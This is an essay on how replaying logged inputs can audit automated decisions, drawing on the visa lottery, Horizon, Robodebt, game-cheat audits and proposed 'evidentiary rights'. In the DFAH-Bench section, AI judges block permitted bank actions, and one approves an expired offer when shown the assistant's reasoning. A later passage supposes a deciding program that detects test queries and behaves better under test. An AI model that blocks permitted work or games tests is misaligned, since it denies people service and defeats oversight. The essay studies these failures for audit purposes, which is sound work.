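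The department posted the results on 1 May 2011. According to the D.C. Circuit (2012), the appeals court in the same case, the department blocked access on 5 May after people complained about the pattern and declared the results invalid on 13 May. By then 22,316 people had learned they had won, and some had quit their jobs or sold land. A group of them sued, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to make the department honour a draw that was not random. The department ran the lottery again.

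The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) attributes the failure to inadequate testing. The department had replaced a commercial statistics program, which had worked for years, with one that a single contractor wrote, tested and ran. The tests checked only that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct.

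A replay would not have revealed the error, because the program ignored the random order and would have picked the same winners from the same numbered list every time. Entrants noticed the problem because the pattern was obvious. If an official had secretly favoured a few hundred people who applied on different days, the public results would probably have looked normal.

### How outsiders could check a draw

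Publishing all the data would not be a good solution, because many applicants don't want anyone to know that they applied. Kroll and colleagues add that some winners may face reprisals at home from people who think they won because they secretly helped the US government. Replacing names with numbers would protect applicants' privacy, but after the draw officials could assign winning numbers to people they favoured. A correctly working version of the lottery also couldn't be replayed, because the software apparently took its random numbers from the operating system without recording a seed.

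The proposed design works as follows:

1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its source code in the Federal Register. It also publishes a random value of its own before anyone applies.
2. When the entry period ends, the department publishes a commitment to all the application data.
3. Outsiders contribute more random values. These could come from a public ceremony like those of state lotteries, from independent organisations, or from a number that each applicant puts on the form.
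4. The department combines these values into a seed and runs the program. It can also mix in a hash of each application, which it cannot choose.
5. It publishes the results with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program and data produce them.
6. If someone disputes the draw, a court or audit agency can order the department to open its commitments, and can then replay the draw.

The joint seed is secure if at least one contributor chooses at random and the others can't react to that choice. Suppose the seed is the last three digits of the sum of all the contributed numbers. The department contributes 417, a charity 268, and the applicants a combined 905. The sum is 1,590, so the seed is 590. If the charity picked its number at random, every seed from 000 to 999 was equally likely, whatever the others contributed.

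This fails if the department chooses last. Knowing 268 and 905, it could pick whatever number gives the seed it wants. If the department publishes its number first, it can't do this, but the charity could. If the contributors don't trust each other, they all have to publish commitments to their numbers before any of them reveals one. Someone who dislikes the likely result could still refuse to reveal a number, so the rules must specify in advance what happens then.

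The department must also fix the list of applicants and its order before anyone knows the seed. Otherwise, Kroll and colleagues warn, it could "shop" for a result by rearranging applications until the people it favours get winning positions. The auditor must also check that the program used the agreed seed. Kroll and colleagues cite an employee of a US lottery association who bought winning tickets after installing software that controlled the draw.

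The design would not have prevented the programming error in 2011. The department would have committed to the faulty program, and the proof would still have been valid. But an oversight body could have inspected the code before the draw, and the commitment would have shown that the draw used the inspected version.

Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge that the design does not stop the department from adding invented applicants to the list before committing to it. If one of them won, the department could give the place to anyone it liked. Proving that the list has no extra entries is difficult, and Kroll and colleagues point to research on secure electronic voting for possible methods.

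### Game players who audited each other

Haeberlen and colleagues built and tested a system that combines replay with a tamper-evident log whose hashes other people hold. They used it to detect cheating in the online shooting game Counterstrike. The players first agree on a copy of the operating system and game. Each then runs this copy in a virtual machine, a program that imitates a whole computer, while a monitor records everything needed to repeat the run. If Alice wants to check Bob, the audit works like this:

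1. Whenever Bob's machine sends a message, the monitor adds it to a hash chain. It attaches the sequence number and the latest hash, signed with Bob's key, and Alice keeps them.
2. Alice signs her own messages, so Bob cannot invent one from her. Both machines also acknowledge every message, so Bob cannot drop one unnoticed.
3. Alice asks for Bob's log and compares it with the signed hashes that she and other players have kept.
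4. She replays the log on her own copy of the agreed software. If it produces different messages from those Bob sent, his machine did not run that software correctly.
5. She can give the log and signed hashes to a third party, who can repeat the check without trusting either player.

Bob cannot fabricate a log as easily as the lender can, because other players already hold evidence of the messages he sent and received. To pass the audit, he would need a log in which the unmodified game sends exactly the messages he sent. No such log exists if he fired more shots than he had ammunition for.

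Haeberlen and colleagues examined 26 cheats from internet forums and concluded that the system could detect all of them, because each had to be installed inside the virtual machine. They expected the system to catch at least four, such as unlimited ammunition, no matter how a programmer rewrote them, but the other 22 might escape if redesigned. The team ran only four of the 26 in actual games, and the audits caught all four and cleared the honest players.

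The frame rate fell by 13%, from 158 to 137 images per second, mostly because of the recording needed for replay rather than the signatures. The compressed log grew by 148 megabytes an hour. Network traffic rose almost tenfold, from 22 to 215.5 kilobits per second, still well within the capacity of a slow home connection. Auditing a log of about 37 minutes took about 34 minutes. These figures come from 2010 hardware and virtual machines with a single processor core, so they are a poor guide to the overhead of auditing a modern AI system.

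An auditor can save time by replaying only some segments of a log. However, a fault in an unchecked segment may permanently change the state of the machine, and later segments will then replay correctly from the altered state.

A full audit can't detect some kinds of cheating. Bob could run an aiming program outside the virtual machine and feed its movements in as if they came from his mouse. The log would record them as ordinary inputs, and the replay would match. To prevent this, Haeberlen and colleagues suggest keyboards and mice that sign their signals. The audit also misses bugs in the agreed software, because Alice's copy has the same bugs.

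The loan case has a similar weak point. An income figure typed in by a clerk is like Bob's mouse movements, because nobody outside the lender has vouched for it. But the lender cannot forge a credit file signed by the bureau, just as Bob cannot forge a message from another player.

### Checking that nothing is missing

A log can omit decisions even if every entry in it is genuine. The simplest safeguard is to number the entries. If the log goes from 1,041 to 1,043, the auditor can ask for 1,042. But if someone cuts off the log after 1,041, there is no visible gap, so the auditor also needs a recent hash or entry number from a source outside the log. Numbering also can't reveal decisions that never reached the log, such as a refusal over the phone.

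The lender could give each applicant a signed receipt with the number and hash of the decision. An applicant whose decision is missing from the log could then prove that it once existed. Detecting a deletion depends on applicants keeping their receipts and checking them against the log. If each applicant independently has a 5% chance of checking, the chance that nobody notices is 95% when the lender deletes one decision and about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) when it deletes 50.

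Applicants can also compare receipts with each other. Two different hashes with the same sequence number would show that the lender keeps more than one log. In Haeberlen and colleagues' game system, if a player refuses to hand over a log, the auditor forwards the request to the other players, whose machines stop communicating with that player until they get an answer. Receipts don't help against invented entries like those in the visa lottery, because there is no real applicant to complain.

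A second record can reveal omissions even if nobody complains. Khatchadourian tested this on the 48 *DFAH-Bench* runs whose logs still agreed perfectly after losing their first call or all their calls. The software component that carried out the calls had made its own record before the log was written, and Khatchadourian left that record unchanged. The table shows how many of the 48 altered logs each check flagged. The results were the same for both kinds of deletion.

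| Check | Altered logs flagged |
|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated runs | 0 of 48 |
| Correct format | 0 of 48 |
| Presence of the required tools | 24 of 48 |
| Comparison with the second record | 48 of 48 |

The check for required tools missed half the altered logs because the tools were optional in those tasks. The comparison with the second record flagged none of the 48 unaltered logs.

This perfect result shows that the comparison works when one record is intact, but not how often both records would be incomplete in practice. The same running process made both records, and Khatchadourian notes that the check could miss an omission they share or an outside effect that neither recorded. Khatchadourian did not test a record made by an independent observer.

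The credit bureau's list of the lender's requests would be more independent, because the lender's software doesn't write it. If the bureau supplied 1,040 credit files in March and the lender's log contains 1,000 decisions, the auditor can ask about the other 40. Some of those applicants may have withdrawn, but the lender should be able to say which ones. Financial auditors similarly check a company's data against outside sources.

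## When the recorded inputs do not reflect the facts

The credit file behind the invented loan refusal contained a mistake. The monthly debt payments of 1,500 dollars included 200 for a car loan that the applicant had paid off on 20 January, six weeks before the decision. The old lender closed the account but never told the credit bureau. The applicant's real payments were 1,300 dollars a month, or 32.5% of income, so the lender should have granted the loan under its own 36% rule.

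An auditor who replays the decision gets the same 37.5% and refusal that were recorded. The safeguards against forged records don't catch the error either, because the record is a true copy of a credit file that was out of date.

A live rerun would not show whether the logged debts were wrong at the time of the refusal, because debts of 1,300 in a later file could also mean that the applicant repaid the car loan afterward. The auditor needs the account's closing date, which is in the old lender's records.

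### Four gaps between the record and the facts

A record can differ from the facts in at least four ways. Distinguishing them helps because the evidence for each is in a different place.

| Gap | Example | Evidence outside the log |
|---|---|---|
| The source was wrong | The credit file lists a loan that the applicant has repaid | The old lender's closing statement |
| The fact changed on its way into the data | A clerk types a monthly income of 4,600 as 4,000 | The payslip |
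| Nobody collected a relevant fact | A relative has offered to guarantee the loan, but the form has no field for this | The applicant's letters and emails |
| A person intervened before or after the program ran | A loan officer tells the applicant to leave out overtime pay, or withdraws an approval by phone | Call recordings and interviews with staff |

The typing error is the easiest to find, because anyone who compares the log with the payslip will see it. The missing guarantee is harder to find because every figure in the log is right, so an auditor could check them all against their sources and find nothing wrong. The withdrawn approval is also hard to find, because the program did approve the loan. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems with automated decisions often start outside the model, for example in the purpose an organisation uses the model for or in what its staff do around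 it.

(A rule that is itself unlawful is a different kind of fault, because it leads to wrong decisions even when the data are true.)

### The Post Office's Horizon system

All four gaps occurred in Horizon, the computer system that the UK's Post Office introduced in its branches in 2000. Self-employed contractors called sub-postmasters run many of the branches, and the technology company Fujitsu runs Horizon. When a branch had less money than Horizon's records showed, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible. It suspended, sued or prosecuted many sub-postmasters.

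*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court's ruling in a case that a group of sub-postmasters brought against the Post Office, explains how the branch accounts worked. Horizon started each accounting period with the cash and stock in the branch, recorded every sale, payment and delivery, and calculated how much the branch should have at the end. The sub-postmaster then counted what was there and entered the result, and any difference from Horizon's figure was a surplus or a shortfall.

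Recalculating the expected amount from the recorded entries is a replay, and a judge did almost exactly this in an earlier case. Lee Castleton ran a branch in the Yorkshire town of Bridlington, where shortfalls built up in early 2004. The Post Office sued him for £25,858.95. Castleton, who had no lawyer at the trial, said that the losses were not real and that Horizon had produced them. Havery (2007), in *Post Office Ltd v Castleton*, took the figures for ten weeks from the branch accounts and added them up again:

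| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Receipts | £873,020.50 |
| Payments | £868,895.76 |
| Receipts minus payments | £4,124.74 |
| Fall in cash and stock | £7,085.35 |
| Shortfall | £11,210.09 |

The branch had taken in £4,124.74 more than it paid out, so its cash and stock should have risen by that amount. Instead they fell by £7,085.35, leaving £11,210.09 unaccounted for. The payments also included £11,752.78 of earlier shortfalls, which the Post Office had let Castleton set aside as if they were expenses. Adding these shortfalls and 47 pence from before the ten weeks to the £11,210.09 gives £22,963.34, the total in the accounts. Castleton accepted that his entries and the arithmetic were correct. Havery therefore called it "inescapable" that Horizon was working properly and that the shortfall was "real, not illusory".

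The calculation does not support this conclusion, because it shows only that Horizon added correctly. Suppose a customer deposits £500 and a fault makes Horizon record the deposit twice. The expected cash rises by £1,000, but the till contains only £500 more, so the branch appears to be £500 short. Anyone who adds up the same entries again will find the same £500 missing.

Havery also relied on a physical count of the cash and stock by a Post Office auditor, who found the branch £25,758.75 short on 23 March 2004. But the count established only what the branch held, and the figure for what it should have held still came from Horizon.

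Other evidence in the case came from outside the accounts. The temporary sub-postmasters who followed Castleton had no large unexplained shortfalls, and a Fujitsu specialist testified that she had found no sign of a fault at his branch, though she said Horizon had caused a problem at a branch in Falkirk. Havery accepted that a few other sub-postmasters had complained about Horizon but refused to hear the facts behind their complaints, because that would have meant "a trial within a trial".

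### How Horizon's data could be wrong

Fraser examined the system in much more detail twelve years later. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Fraser found that throughout the period from 2000 to 2017 there was a material risk of Horizon causing shortfalls like those in dispute, though the experts agreed that the version introduced in 2017 was relatively robust.

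The experts agreed that some discrepancies in branch accounts came from wrong data supplied by outside companies, such as those whose bills people paid at the counter.

Other errors arose when facts were entered or stored as data. In Castleton's branch, a handwritten count recorded £254.60 in 20-pence coins, but Horizon's figure that evening was £2,654.60. Havery thought someone might have mistyped the amount, and the error did not affect the weekly accounts. Software could also introduce errors. In 2002, Horizon's central computers stored one penny as £0.0099, read this as zero and reported a discrepancy that did not exist.

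In 2001, engineers from Royal Mail reported seeing "phantom transactions" that nobody had entered. A Fujitsu employee also watched a terminal register screen presses overnight with no sign that anyone had touched it. Fujitsu blamed user error, but Fraser rejected this and inferred a bug. If the log contained the false presses, a replay would have reproduced the phantom transactions.

Horizon was also deliberately designed without a way to record that a sub-postmaster disputed a figure. To open for the next accounting period, sub-postmasters had to complete a statement based on Horizon's figures. They had to make up a shortfall of less than £150 themselves, and could either pay a larger one at once or ask for time. They could dispute a figure by phoning a helpline, but the accounts looked the same whether or not they did. A log of the helpline's calls would have shown the dispute.

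Finally, Fujitsu staff outside the branch could insert, edit or delete transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and an inserted transaction could look as though the sub-postmaster had made it. According to the sub-postmasters' expert, staff used one of the most powerful access roles 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Nobody could establish what they had done each time. Fujitsu had no logs of such access from before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when a user logged on and off.

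The 2019 judgment shows why recalculating the accounts could not have cleared Castleton or any other sub-postmaster. If Horizon duplicated a deposit or a Fujitsu employee inserted a transaction, the recalculation would have included the false entry, and each new calculation would have made the sub-postmaster look more clearly at fault. The judgment does not prove that Castleton's shortfall was false, because Fraser did not rule on individual branch accounts.

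### Evidence that could have cleared them

The Post Office's expert, whose account of bookkeeping Fraser reproduces, distinguished two kinds of check. The first tests whether the books agree with each other and can be done at a desk. The second tests them against "external reality" and takes more work, because someone has to count the stock, check the bank balance and ask other people. Recalculating a branch's accounts is a check of the first kind. To find a duplicated deposit, an investigator would have had to compare Horizon's entries with the customer's receipt or the bank's records.

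A more detailed log can also help. Horizon kept what Fraser calls audit data, which included every key pressed in a branch, but the Post Office usually relied on simpler management data. In October 2012, the management data for a branch in Lepton recorded that the sub-postmaster had cancelled a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. The Post Office charged him for it. He paid, but denied cancelling anything and hired a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data and found that the sub-postmaster had not cancelled the payment.

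Fraser therefore said that the Post Office should consult the audit data whenever it has a serious dispute with a sub-postmaster. The Post Office had been reluctant, perhaps partly because Fujitsu charged for requests above a yearly limit. Fraser describes the audit data as complete and accurate, but elsewhere mentions gaps and duplicates in it, so even this log needed some checking against outside evidence.

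Sub-postmasters could do little of this checking themselves. They could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and had to print them on till rolls. Fraser found that they could not identify the causes of discrepancies without the Post Office's help. Yet according to a summary of the Castleton ruling published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the sub-postmaster had to prove the account wrong because he had produced the accounts on which the claim was based. Havery added that the burden of proof made no difference to the result.

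### Ballot images and paper ballots

In many places, a scanner takes a picture of each paper ballot and counts the votes. Election officials can check the count against the ballots themselves, or they can run the stored pictures through different software. Rerunning the pictures will reveal a mistake in the counting program. But if dirt on the scanner's glass hid a voter's mark, or the scanner took two pictures of the same ballot, the second program will work from the same faulty pictures, and so will people who recount them by eye.

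A hand check of the paper ballots avoids this because the paper does not depend on the scanner. Officials don't have to check every ballot. They could draw a random sample and compare each ballot in it with the vote the scanner recorded. If the scanner misread 2% of the ballots, a random sample of 200 would include at least one misread ballot about 98% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰).

The paper ballots are useful only if officials have kept them safe. If someone has removed or replaced ballots since the election, a hand check will give a wrong answer, and the pictures may be better evidence. A hand check also can't show that officials wrongly turned a voter away, because that person never filled in a ballot.

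In the loan case, the credit file is like the picture of the ballot, because it is the bureau's copy of information from other companies. The old lender's account is the closest thing to the paper ballot.

### Facts signed at the source

One remedy is to get each fact directly from an organisation that has first-hand knowledge of it. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, published in June, proposes a system of this kind for AI agents. It is modelled on how institutions control people such as doctors, who need evidence from independent bodies before they can take certain actions. The examples in the paper are an agent that releases software and one that prescribes a controlled drug. For an agent that grants loans, the system would work like this:

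1. The agent requests permission to grant a particular loan. A central hub replies with a random identifier and a list of the facts it requires.
2. The agent asks a separate source for each fact. The employer states the applicant's income, and each lender states what the applicant owes. The source signs its statement together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks that every statement is present, has a valid signature, belongs to this request and has not expired. It then applies a fixed rule, and grants permission only if the rule allows it.
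4. The hub stores the decision and the signed statements in a tamper-evident log, so that a third party can check the signatures and apply the rule again.

This would prevent some of the errors described above. A clerk could not mistype the income, and nobody at the lender could change it unnoticed. If the old lender directly reported what the applicant owed, the bureau's outdated file would not matter.

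But as Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, a valid signature shows who made a statement, not whether it is true. If the old lender had forgotten to close the account in its own books, it would have signed a statement showing a debt of 200 a month. A fact can also change between the signing and the decision. A short expiry time reduces this risk but does not remove it. The hub also cannot consider a fact that is not on its list, such as the relative's guarantee.

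The system also refuses permission if any statement is missing. This is a sensible precaution before an agent prescribes a dangerous drug, but loan applicants could be turned down because a former employer had not answered a request. Salfeld-Nebgen adds that collecting several statements takes time and may cost too much for routine decisions. The paper offers a proof of concept and worked examples, so it does not show how often real sources would sign something false.

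### Asking the source again

An auditor can also check a recorded input against its original source after the decision, much as financial auditors trace entries to source documents. The auditor would ask the old lender what the applicant owed on 3 March, whereas a live rerun would retrieve what the bureau's file contains now.

The old lender may no longer have the answer, especially if it has deleted the data. Two sources may also disagree, and it may be unclear which is right. The Post Office regularly compared Horizon's data with data from the banks and other companies it worked for, and since 2006 it has issued more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts every year. Sub-postmasters disputed some of the corrections relating to the bank Santander, and Fraser calculated from the Post Office's figures that about one in four of those disputed corrections was wrong. An auditor who finds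 a discrepancy should therefore look for a third piece of evidence, such as a bank statement, before deciding which source to believe.

### Letting people correct their own data

The applicant knows that the car loan is paid off, so the easiest remedy may be to show people their data before or soon after a decision and let them object. Someone must then check the objection, because applicants may be mistaken or lie. The record should also include the objection, which Horizon's design did not allow.

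If a lender corrects only the mistakes that people report, it will fix wrongful refusals but miss wrongful approvals. An applicant whose file omits a debt, for example, will probably get the loan and has no reason to complain. To find both kinds of error, an auditor would have to check a random sample of all decisions against the original sources.

People also need to know which data the lender used and where they came from. The file may have passed through several companies, and Singh and colleagues propose recording this chain, partly so that people can tell which organisation is responsible for a decision. With such a record, the applicant in the loan case would know to contact the old lender as well as the bureau. Otherwise, the bureau might correct its file and then receive the same wrong information from the old lender the next month.

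### What the EU's highest court requires

The dispute over Dun & Bradstreet's credit assessment shows how hard it can be to get this information. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that heard her case, that score indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

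An expert appointed by that court said that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert said it should also list the scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the disclosure. With this, she or someone helping her could have come close to replaying the score.

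By contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company had sent her a different result from the one it actually reached, it also had to explain how it reached the actual result.

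EU data protection law gives people a separate right to see the personal data that an organisation holds about them, partly so that they can check the data and have errors corrected. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled out national laws that automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. A regulator that obtained the formula and the data this way could replay the decision on the person's behalf.

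### How replay helps someone dispute a decision

Replay can help the applicant find the closed account, although it cannot detect the account itself. If the record is genuine, a match lets the applicant look for the error in the two recorded amounts instead of the program. The rule allows debts of up to $1,440 a month on an income of $4,000, so the applicant needs to find only $60 a month of debt that should not be there. The closed car loan accounts for $200.

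The auditor can then run version 2.3 again with debts of 1,300. The result is 32.5% and an approval, which shows that the mistake in the credit file caused the refusal. The EU court suggested giving the customer in Austria this kind of information. Without a record of the inputs, the lender could claim that it would have refused the loan anyway.

This works only if the record is detailed enough. The lender's record contains the total of 1,500 but not the individual debts, so the applicant would have to get the credit file from the bureau, which may have changed it by then. The lender should have kept the itemised file. Even the itemised file would not help if the problem were a fact that nobody collected or a phone call from a loan officer, because the applicant would find nothing wrong in it.

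A match can also harm the person it is supposed to help if others treat it as proof that the inputs were true. Havery's correct arithmetic counted against Castleton in this way. An auditor who reports a match should therefore list the inputs with it and state which ones somebody has checked against an original source. In the loan case, the list would have shown that nobody had checked the debts.

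## Using replay to test the rule itself

Even if an auditor has checked every recorded input against its source, a bad rule will turn that accurate data into a wrong decision, and every replay will repeat it. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that began in 2015, produced wrong decisions this way on a very large scale.

### Robodebt

Australia pays income support by the fortnight, and its Social Security Act bases the amount on what a person actually earned in that fortnight. Robodebt was meant to find people who had earned more than they declared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, describes the calculation:

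1. The Department of Human Services took a person's earnings for the year from the tax office.
2. It spread them evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared this average with the income the person had declared for each fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, it asked the person to show that the declared figure was right.
5. If the person failed to do so, it demanded repayment of the benefits that the supposed extra income ruled out.

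Suppose someone earned $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lost the job and correctly declared no income for the other 13. The $26,000 total averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights, so the program calculates $1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight without work. Under a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, an income of $1,000 would reduce the payment to $50. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total, although the person owes nothing.

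Every replay would give $5,850. The annual total is true and the arithmetic is correct, so this fault differs from the one in the loan case, where the credit file was outdated. To find the fault here, an auditor has to compare the rule with the Act, or the average with the person's payslips.

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes a casual worker, Ms D, whom the system charged $2,203.24. She asked online for a reassessment and said she received a text message at 2 a.m. the next day saying that the debt stood. When a specialist recalculated the debt from her payslips, it fell to $332.21. The debt of a security guard, who said he had claimed benefits only while out of work, fell from $3,777.43 to zero.

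Glenn nevertheless concluded, after examining the program's business rules, that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department. A successful replay would show much the same thing, but not whether the law allowed a debt to be based on an average. Glenn noticed that the department had never modelled how many debts were too high, and suggested testing a large sample. But according to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), ministers and officials later cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that Robodebt was legal.

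Government lawyers had spotted the problem in 2014 by reading the Act. Officials withheld the lawyers' advice from the Ombudsman and later supplied it with a false explanation, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the investigation. In 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes a method similar to Robodebt's, called income apportionment, which spread earnings over two or more benefit fortnights when the law did not permit it.

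The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended letting independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. It also asked the government to consider a body that would audit such decisions for fairness as well as technical faults.

### Consistent and wrong

Robodebt correctly applied a bad rule, but a program can also misapply a good rule just as consistently. Khatchadourian tested this in *DFAH-Bench* with two automated judges that decided whether a bank's AI assistant could carry out a proposed action. The written rule was to block the action if the evidence ruled it out, send it for review if evidence was missing, and otherwise allow it. For example, a judge should block a referral bonus if the offer has expired, but send it for review if nobody has established today's date.

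Khatchadourian wrote 108 situations, a third permitted, a third forbidden and a third lacking evidence, and put each one to both judges three times. One judge was a general language model that generated its verdict, and the other was a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers. A few requests produced no usable verdict, so the totals vary.

| Measure | Fixed-choice judge | Generative judge |
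|---|---|---|
| Average share of the most common verdict | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| Verdicts that matched the written rule | 175 of 321 (54.5%) | 261 of 316 (82.6%) |
| Situations judged wrongly all three times | 46 | 9 |
| Permitted actions blocked | 40 of 107 | 0 of 106 |
| Actions allowed although evidence was missing | 36 of 108 | 6 of 107 |

An auditor who relied on repetition would have preferred the fixed-choice judge, which was the worse of the two. The figure of 54.5% makes it look somewhat worse than it was, because in 70 of its 146 errors it blocked an action that should have gone to review, and either verdict stops the action. But it was still worse if one counts only whether the action went ahead, with 76 errors to the generative judge's 8.

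Khatchadourian could count these errors because each invented situation came with a correct answer. Real decisions rarely come with one, so an auditor usually needs a test that doesn't require it.

### Changing one input

A changed-input replay alters a recorded value and runs the same version again:

*y*′ = *f*(*x*′, *v*, *s*, *e*′)

where *x*′ is the recorded input with one value changed. The auditor needs no correct answer, only a view about which changes ought to matter. In the loan case, an auditor can find the limit of $1,440 in monthly debts without reading the code, by trying an amount halfway between one that leads to approval and one that leads to refusal, and repeating. Ten runs are enough to narrow a range of $1,000 to about a dollar. If the program that really ran had a cap of 33%, the decision would switch at $1,320 instead.

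The method would also have exposed a weakness in Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's overview, the program often averaged earnings over whatever employment period the employer had reported, and employers did not have to be more precise than the financial year. In the $26,000 example, if the employer had reported the actual half-year, the program would have calculated an average of $2,000 over 13 fortnights and no debt for the other 13. An auditor who changed only the end date would have seen the $5,850 debt disappear, although the person had earned the same money on the same days.

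**Testing a stated reason.** Suppose again that the program also refuses anyone with less than a year in a job, although the lender gave only the debts as its reason. The auditor runs four versions of the application, the first of them unchanged:

| Monthly debts | Time in job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 6 months | Refuse |
| 1,300 | 6 months | Refuse |
| 1,500 | 2 years | Refuse |
| 1,300 | 2 years | Approve |

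Lowering the debts alone does not reverse the refusal, and neither does lengthening the time in the job. An auditor who changed one value at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although each was enough for a refusal. The auditor therefore has to change inputs in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A program with 20 inputs has 190 pairs to test, plus groups of three or more.

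**Testing for a protected attribute.** If the record includes gender, the auditor can switch it for every applicant and re-run the batch. Any decision that changes shows that the program uses gender. If none changes, the program may still rely on something correlated with gender. Kroll and colleagues give time in a job as an example, because women who leave work to have children lower the average for all women. The lender could therefore refuse more women than men under its one-year condition, even though switching the recorded gender has no effect. Removing such a proxy isn't always right, since it may also contain information the lender has a legitimate reason to use.

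**Testing sensitivity to small errors.** The applicant's refusal depends on $60 of monthly debt, or 4% of the recorded amount. If credit files are often wrong by more than 4%, a person should review this case before the lender acts on it. An applicant whose debts take up 60% of income would be refused even with an error of that size. An auditor can estimate how much of a batch is this fragile by shifting each input by a plausible error and counting the decisions that change.

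### Where changed inputs mislead

A changed-input replay shows what the program would have done with different data. This can differ from what would have happened if the person's life had been different, because facts tend to change together. Raising the applicant's income to $4,200 lowers the ratio to 35.7%, so the simple debt rule approves the application. But if the applicant could earn $4,200 only by moving to a new employer, a lender with the one-year condition would refuse it.

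Some changes produce a person who could not exist, such as when an auditor changes an applicant's age from 58 to 25 but leaves 30 years of work history in place. A fixed rule will still apply its conditions as written. But a model trained on past cases had no such applicant in its training data, so its output may show little about how it treats real 25-year-olds.

It is hard to change only one thing about a text. In another *DFAH-Bench* experiment, the assistant proposed to grant a customer access to an expired referral offer. The fixed-choice judge approved this in 18 of 20 requests that included the assistant's written reasoning, and in 1 of 20 after Khatchadourian removed it. Removing the reasoning also made the text shorter, and Khatchadourian points out that the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

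Random variation in outputs can look like the effect of a change. The agent from the section on comparison, which gives its usual answer 90% of the time, will disagree with itself in 18% of pairs of runs on the same input. The auditor therefore has to repeat the unchanged case and count only the disagreement above that baseline. Khatchadourian did this when testing whether the two judges reacted to changes that should make no difference, such as renamed identifiers and a different layout of the same data. When the identifiers and layout changed together, altered verdicts rose 10 percentage points more for the fixed-choice judge than for the generative one. Missing verdicts ruled out the planned significance tests, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

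### A right to run the test

The person refused a loan usually can't run any of these tests, because the lender has the program. The EU's highest court suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result, but the company would then choose which changes to report. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes "evidentiary rights" that would let the affected person choose. The main provisions are:

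- The person asks for access within 30 days of a harmful decision and may submit up to 50 altered versions of the application.
- The organisation must run them on the version of the model that made the decision. If it has not kept that version, this counts against it.
- The person sees the resulting scores and rankings but not the model's code or training data.
- A large effect from a change that ought not to matter is grounds for an appeal, and the organisation must then justify it.

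Regulators would define which changes should not matter, such as a different name or a rewording of the same fact. An effect would count as large if it reversed the outcome or moved the person by more than 15 percentile points. Near the threshold, a move of more than 5 points would be enough, as would a consistent pattern across at least three changes.

In Stewart's example, an automated hiring screen rejects Maria, aged 58, with a score of 0.42. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. This looks like age discrimination, but if her application still lists jobs from the 1990s, it now describes an impossible person. If she removes those jobs, she also removes experience that an employer may value. Stewart would leave such questions to whoever decides the appeal. That seems right, though it means Maria can use the test to raise a claim of discrimination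 but not to settle it.

Randomness is a more practical problem for the proposal. Suppose the model gives its usual answer 90% of the time and the original decision was the usual one. If a person submits ten changes that have no effect, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them returns a different decision (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The person would have to use some of the 50 queries to resubmit the original application.

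To show why access matters, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions and coded them all alone. In the resolved cases, people who obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those who didn't won 1 of 11. This difference doesn't establish that access helps people win, because lawyers turn down claims they cannot prove, and people with strong claims are more likely to obtain evidence in the first place. Stewart says the pattern almost certainly reflects this selection and bases the proposal on procedural fairness instead.

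An organisation could also cheat by recognising test queries and treating them more favourably than real applications, much as some carmakers' software detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran. Stewart suggests that regulators run unannounced tests with changes the organisation does not expect. A commitment to the program, published before the decisions, would help show that the tested version was the original, but it would not prevent cheating if the original program already recognised test queries.

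### Old cases under a new rule

The lender can also keep the inputs the same and change the rule. Suppose it is considering raising its cap from 36% to 40% and has 1,000 logged applications from March. It runs the new rule on all of them and finds that 80 refusals become approvals. This count is exact as long as the log contains everything the new rule needs, and the lender can review each of the 80 applications before adopting the change.

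The lender cannot learn from the count whether those 80 people would have repaid, because it refused them and so has no repayment history with them. The people it approved all had lower ratios, so using their records to predict how the 80 would behave assumes that the cap makes no difference. Kroll and colleagues mention random choices as a way to learn from experience. The lender could approve a small random share of applicants with ratios between 36% and 40% and see how many fall behind. This costs money if they default, but it gives the lender repayment data that replay cannot produce.

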